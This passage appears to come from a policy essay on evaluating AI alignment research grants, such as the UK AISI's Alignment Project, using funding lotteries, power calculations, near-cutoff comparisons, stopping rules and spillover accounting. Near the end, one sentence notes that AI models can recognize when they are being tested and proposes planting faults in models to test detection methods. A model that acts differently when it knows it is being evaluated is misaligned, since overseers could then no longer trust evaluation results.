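Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, describe two ways that funders use lotteries. Several, including the British Academy, draw lots among all the applications that reach a minimum standard. This gives an evaluator many cases to compare, but a proposal can lose to one that is clearly worse. The Swiss National Science Foundation instead estimates a range for the quality of each proposal. It funds those whose whole range is above the funding line, rejects those whose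 whole range is below it, and draws lots among the rest. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder with a complete and correct statistical model of its reviews never needs a lottery to choose well. They propose a lottery for funders without such a model, but an evaluator would draw lots for a simpler reason, to learn what the grants do.

### Would the Alignment Project have been large enough?

In its first round, AISI received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Suppose it had funded the 10 best outright and drawn lots for the other 50 grants among the next 100 applications. Suppose 20 percent of projects would succeed without a grant, because their teams find other money or do a smaller version, and 40 percent would succeed with one. On average, 20 of the 50 projects that won the draw would succeed, compared with 10 of the 50 that lost.

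Luck would make the observed gap larger or smaller than 20 percentage points. Its typical error is:

*√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.089, or about 9 points*

Researchers usually count a gap as real only if it is at least about twice the typical error, or roughly 18 points here. A true gap of 20 points is barely above that, so the trial would detect it only about 61 percent of the time. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power and usually want it to be at least 80 percent.

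| True success rate with a grant | Rise from 20% | Chance of detecting it with 100 applications | Applications needed for 80% power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 10 points | 21% | 580 |
| 40% | 20 points | 61% | 160 |
| 45% | 25 points | About 80% | 100 |
| 50% | 30 points | 91% | 70 |

A small trial can also overstate an effect. If the true rise is 10 points, the trial can detect it only when the observed gap reaches about 18 points by chance, so the published figure would be nearly double the true rise.

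With a second draw of the same size, the chance of detecting a 20-point rise would increase from 61 percent to about 89 percent. A draw limited to the actual shortlist would be less likely to detect it. If AISI had funded 30 of the 101 outright, rejected 11 and drawn lots among the remaining 60 for the other 30 grants, the chance would have been about 41 percent.

The timing of the draw affects what it measures. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave shortlisted teams four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor. A draw after those four weeks would measure the effect of the grant alone, since the losers would have had the same help. A draw before them would measure the combined effect of the grant and the help. Either way, applicants should have to agree in advance that evaluators can follow their work if they lose, because otherwise the program will have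 little data on the losers.

### What funders have learned from lotteries

A small trial can leave the effect of research grants uncertain. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a lottery for some grants in 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 of the researchers in the draw for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published papers at 0.95 times the rate of losers, but the plausible range ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants might have reduced publications by as much as a third or raised them by almost 40 percent. HERC, a health economics center at Oxford, calls the results inconclusive but the trial an important proof of concept.

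The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has run a larger lottery since 2022. The number of applicants per round has risen from about 600 to over 1,100, and about 60 percent of them meet the minimum standard and enter the draw. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11 to 17 percent. But their share of applications also rose, from 13 to 19 percent, so most of the change probably came from who applied. The academy has extended the trial to 2028. Its grants last up to two years, and three years wasn't long enough to judge the research they funded.

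The NSF may soon provide better evidence. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, promises that the agency will better measure and learn from how it evaluates and supports science. Wang reports that the NSF announced an Office of Metascience in September 2026 and has proposed trials of "golden tickets," which let one reviewer rescue a proposal that the others would reject. In Wang's study of conference papers, choosing papers that one reviewer liked unusually well did about as well as a lottery, judged by citations, and worse than choosing those with the next-highest average scores. Citations to conference papers aren't the same as the value of a grant, but the result is a reason to test golden tickets against selection by average score before adopting them.

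### Comparing applicants near the cutoff

If a funder refuses to use a lottery, an evaluator can compare narrow winners with narrow losers, as Howell did. This can also work for finished rounds. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted applications, and AISI could still follow what happened to them. But if only 20 applications on each side of the cutoff are similar enough to compare, the chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent is about 29 percent. The comparison also fails if the board that makes the final decisions moves its favorites above the cutoff.

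Losing track of some applicants can reverse the result. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compares young scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant. The later papers of those who missed received more citations on average. The two groups did not differ significantly in later NSF funding, which is evidence against the explanation that those who missed found money elsewhere.

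The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) examined more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programs and again found that near misses who applied a second time had the higher citation impact. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind* explains that this is probably because unsuccessful applicants are more likely to try again if their research has gone well. Those who don't reapply disappear from the data, so the finding doesn't show that rejection is good for scientists. An evaluation of alignment grants should follow everyone who applied, including people who leave the field.

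### Staggered rounds

If a government plans to fund all the good applicants eventually, it can choose by lottery who goes first. Half might start in 2027 and half in 2029, and until 2029 the second half serves as a comparison group. The same method works for whole research topics.

Delaying some grants until a second round is easier to defend in public because no team loses a grant permanently. However, this design can measure only what the grants achieve in the first two years, and some teams will give up or find other money while they wait. A government that expects dangerous systems soon may not want to delay good research at all. It also has to keep its promise of a second round, and the second round planned for the Alignment Project seems to have stalled.

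### Deciding when to stop

Suppose that 12 of 50 funded projects succeed, compared with 10 of 50 unfunded ones. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 20, so the grants may have doubled the success rate even though critics will say the program failed. Under a rule that ended funding unless the result was statistically significant, a program that really did double the success rate would have a 39 percent chance of being canceled.

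A better rule is to end funding when the whole plausible range for the improvement is below the minimum that would justify the cost. Officials can estimate that minimum with the kind of break-even calculation described earlier. If it is 15 points, 100 applications would meet the rule only if the funded projects did worse than the unfunded ones, so officials should plan to combine several rounds before applying it.

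The plan can also set conditions for the other outcomes. If no leading developer has adopted any of the methods after four years, the government should stop funding similar methods and find out why. If a method makes models much more capable without making them safer, the program shouldn't renew its grant, however many people use it.

These rules should apply to groups of grants, because most risky projects will fail. Wang notes that the clearest evidence that a funding rule produced more exceptional research comes from a scheme that tolerated failure for years. Canceling each project at its first setback would discourage work on the ideas that Rosenblatt wants the government to fund.

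### What a comparison of grants misses

Even a large lottery is probably too small to show whether grants lead to breakthroughs, the most important result. If 1 grant in 200 leads to a breakthrough, there is a 78 percent chance that 50 grants will produce none. If one does occur, a difference of one breakthrough between funded and unfunded applicants would not show that the program works. Evaluators can trace how the breakthrough happened and ask experts how much later it would otherwise have come, as Mathematica did for microchips, but this provides much weaker evidence than a trial.

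Comparing funded teams with unfunded ones can also miss the program's effects on the unfunded teams. Suppose the funded teams publish a useful tool that raises the unfunded teams' success rate from 20 to 30 percent. If the funded teams succeed 40 percent of the time, the measured effect is only 10 points, although the program has helped both groups. The comparison can also overstate the program's benefit. If the funded teams hire researchers whom the unfunded teams needed, the gap grows partly because the program has harmed the unfunded teams.

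An evaluator can look for spillovers by randomly choosing which research topics to fund, then comparing all the work in each topic, including work by people without grants. This is harder in alignment research because it has few topics and ideas move easily between them. Recording salaries, vacancies and where new researchers came from would also help. These figures can't prove that the program caused a change, but a sharp rise in pay without more researchers would be a warning.

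### Judging the program as a whole

In *The Science of Moonshots*, a review of large programs published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mohsin (2026) argues that such programs need both a clear goal and a clear way to reach it. The Human Brain Project aimed to simulate a whole human brain on a computer, though scientists objected from the start that the technology didn't exist. After ten years and €1 billion, the project had advanced neuroscience but had not built the simulation.

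Critics made the same objection to the Human Genome Project, and they were right that existing methods of reading DNA were too slow. The project invested first in better methods and succeeded. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the program has identified the missing technology, and will find out early if anyone can build it, than to ask only whether the technology exists at the start.

Alignment research lacks a trustworthy way to tell whether a method works on models that can recognize when they are being tested. A program could spend its first two years mainly on developing one, and expand only if outside teams can use the resulting tests to catch faults deliberately planted in a model.

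Mohsin also recommends that each program have its own team of researchers to study how well it is working and help it adjust. That team would run the lottery, follow the rejected applicants and publish the results. It needs a budget that the program's leaders can't cut, because they may not like what it finds. Mohsin believes that authority to make risky decisions should be concentrated in a few people who are accountable for a defined result, as at DARPA. She admits that there is little evidence about moonshots, and her best-known examples are famous because they succeeded. Her advice is a sensible starting point, but this evidence can't show that a program that follows it will work.

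### How to report spillovers

A program should report spillovers separately from its main results. Otherwise its managers can call it a success because its researchers started companies, even if it made no models safer.

Suppose a funded method makes a medical AI system more reliable, and hospitals would pay an extra $10 million a year for the improved system. They would pay $6 million because they expect fewer harmful errors and $4 million because the system saves doctors' time. If the program has already counted the avoided harm toward its main goal, only the $4 million a year is a spillover, because adding the full $10 million would count the benefit of fewer errors twice.

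The report also needs to estimate what would have happened without the program. If the developer would have found a similar method two years later, the program should be credited with two years of the benefit, or $8 million. An economy-wide model won't show when the developer would have found it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* warns that such models give very different answers depending on how economists design them.

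Finally, the report has to include the harms. If the program hired engineers away from other research that was worth $3 million more than their pay, the net spillover falls to $5 million. If the method also helped developers build more powerful models sooner, the report should list that effect next to the $5 million, even if nobody can estimate its dollar value.
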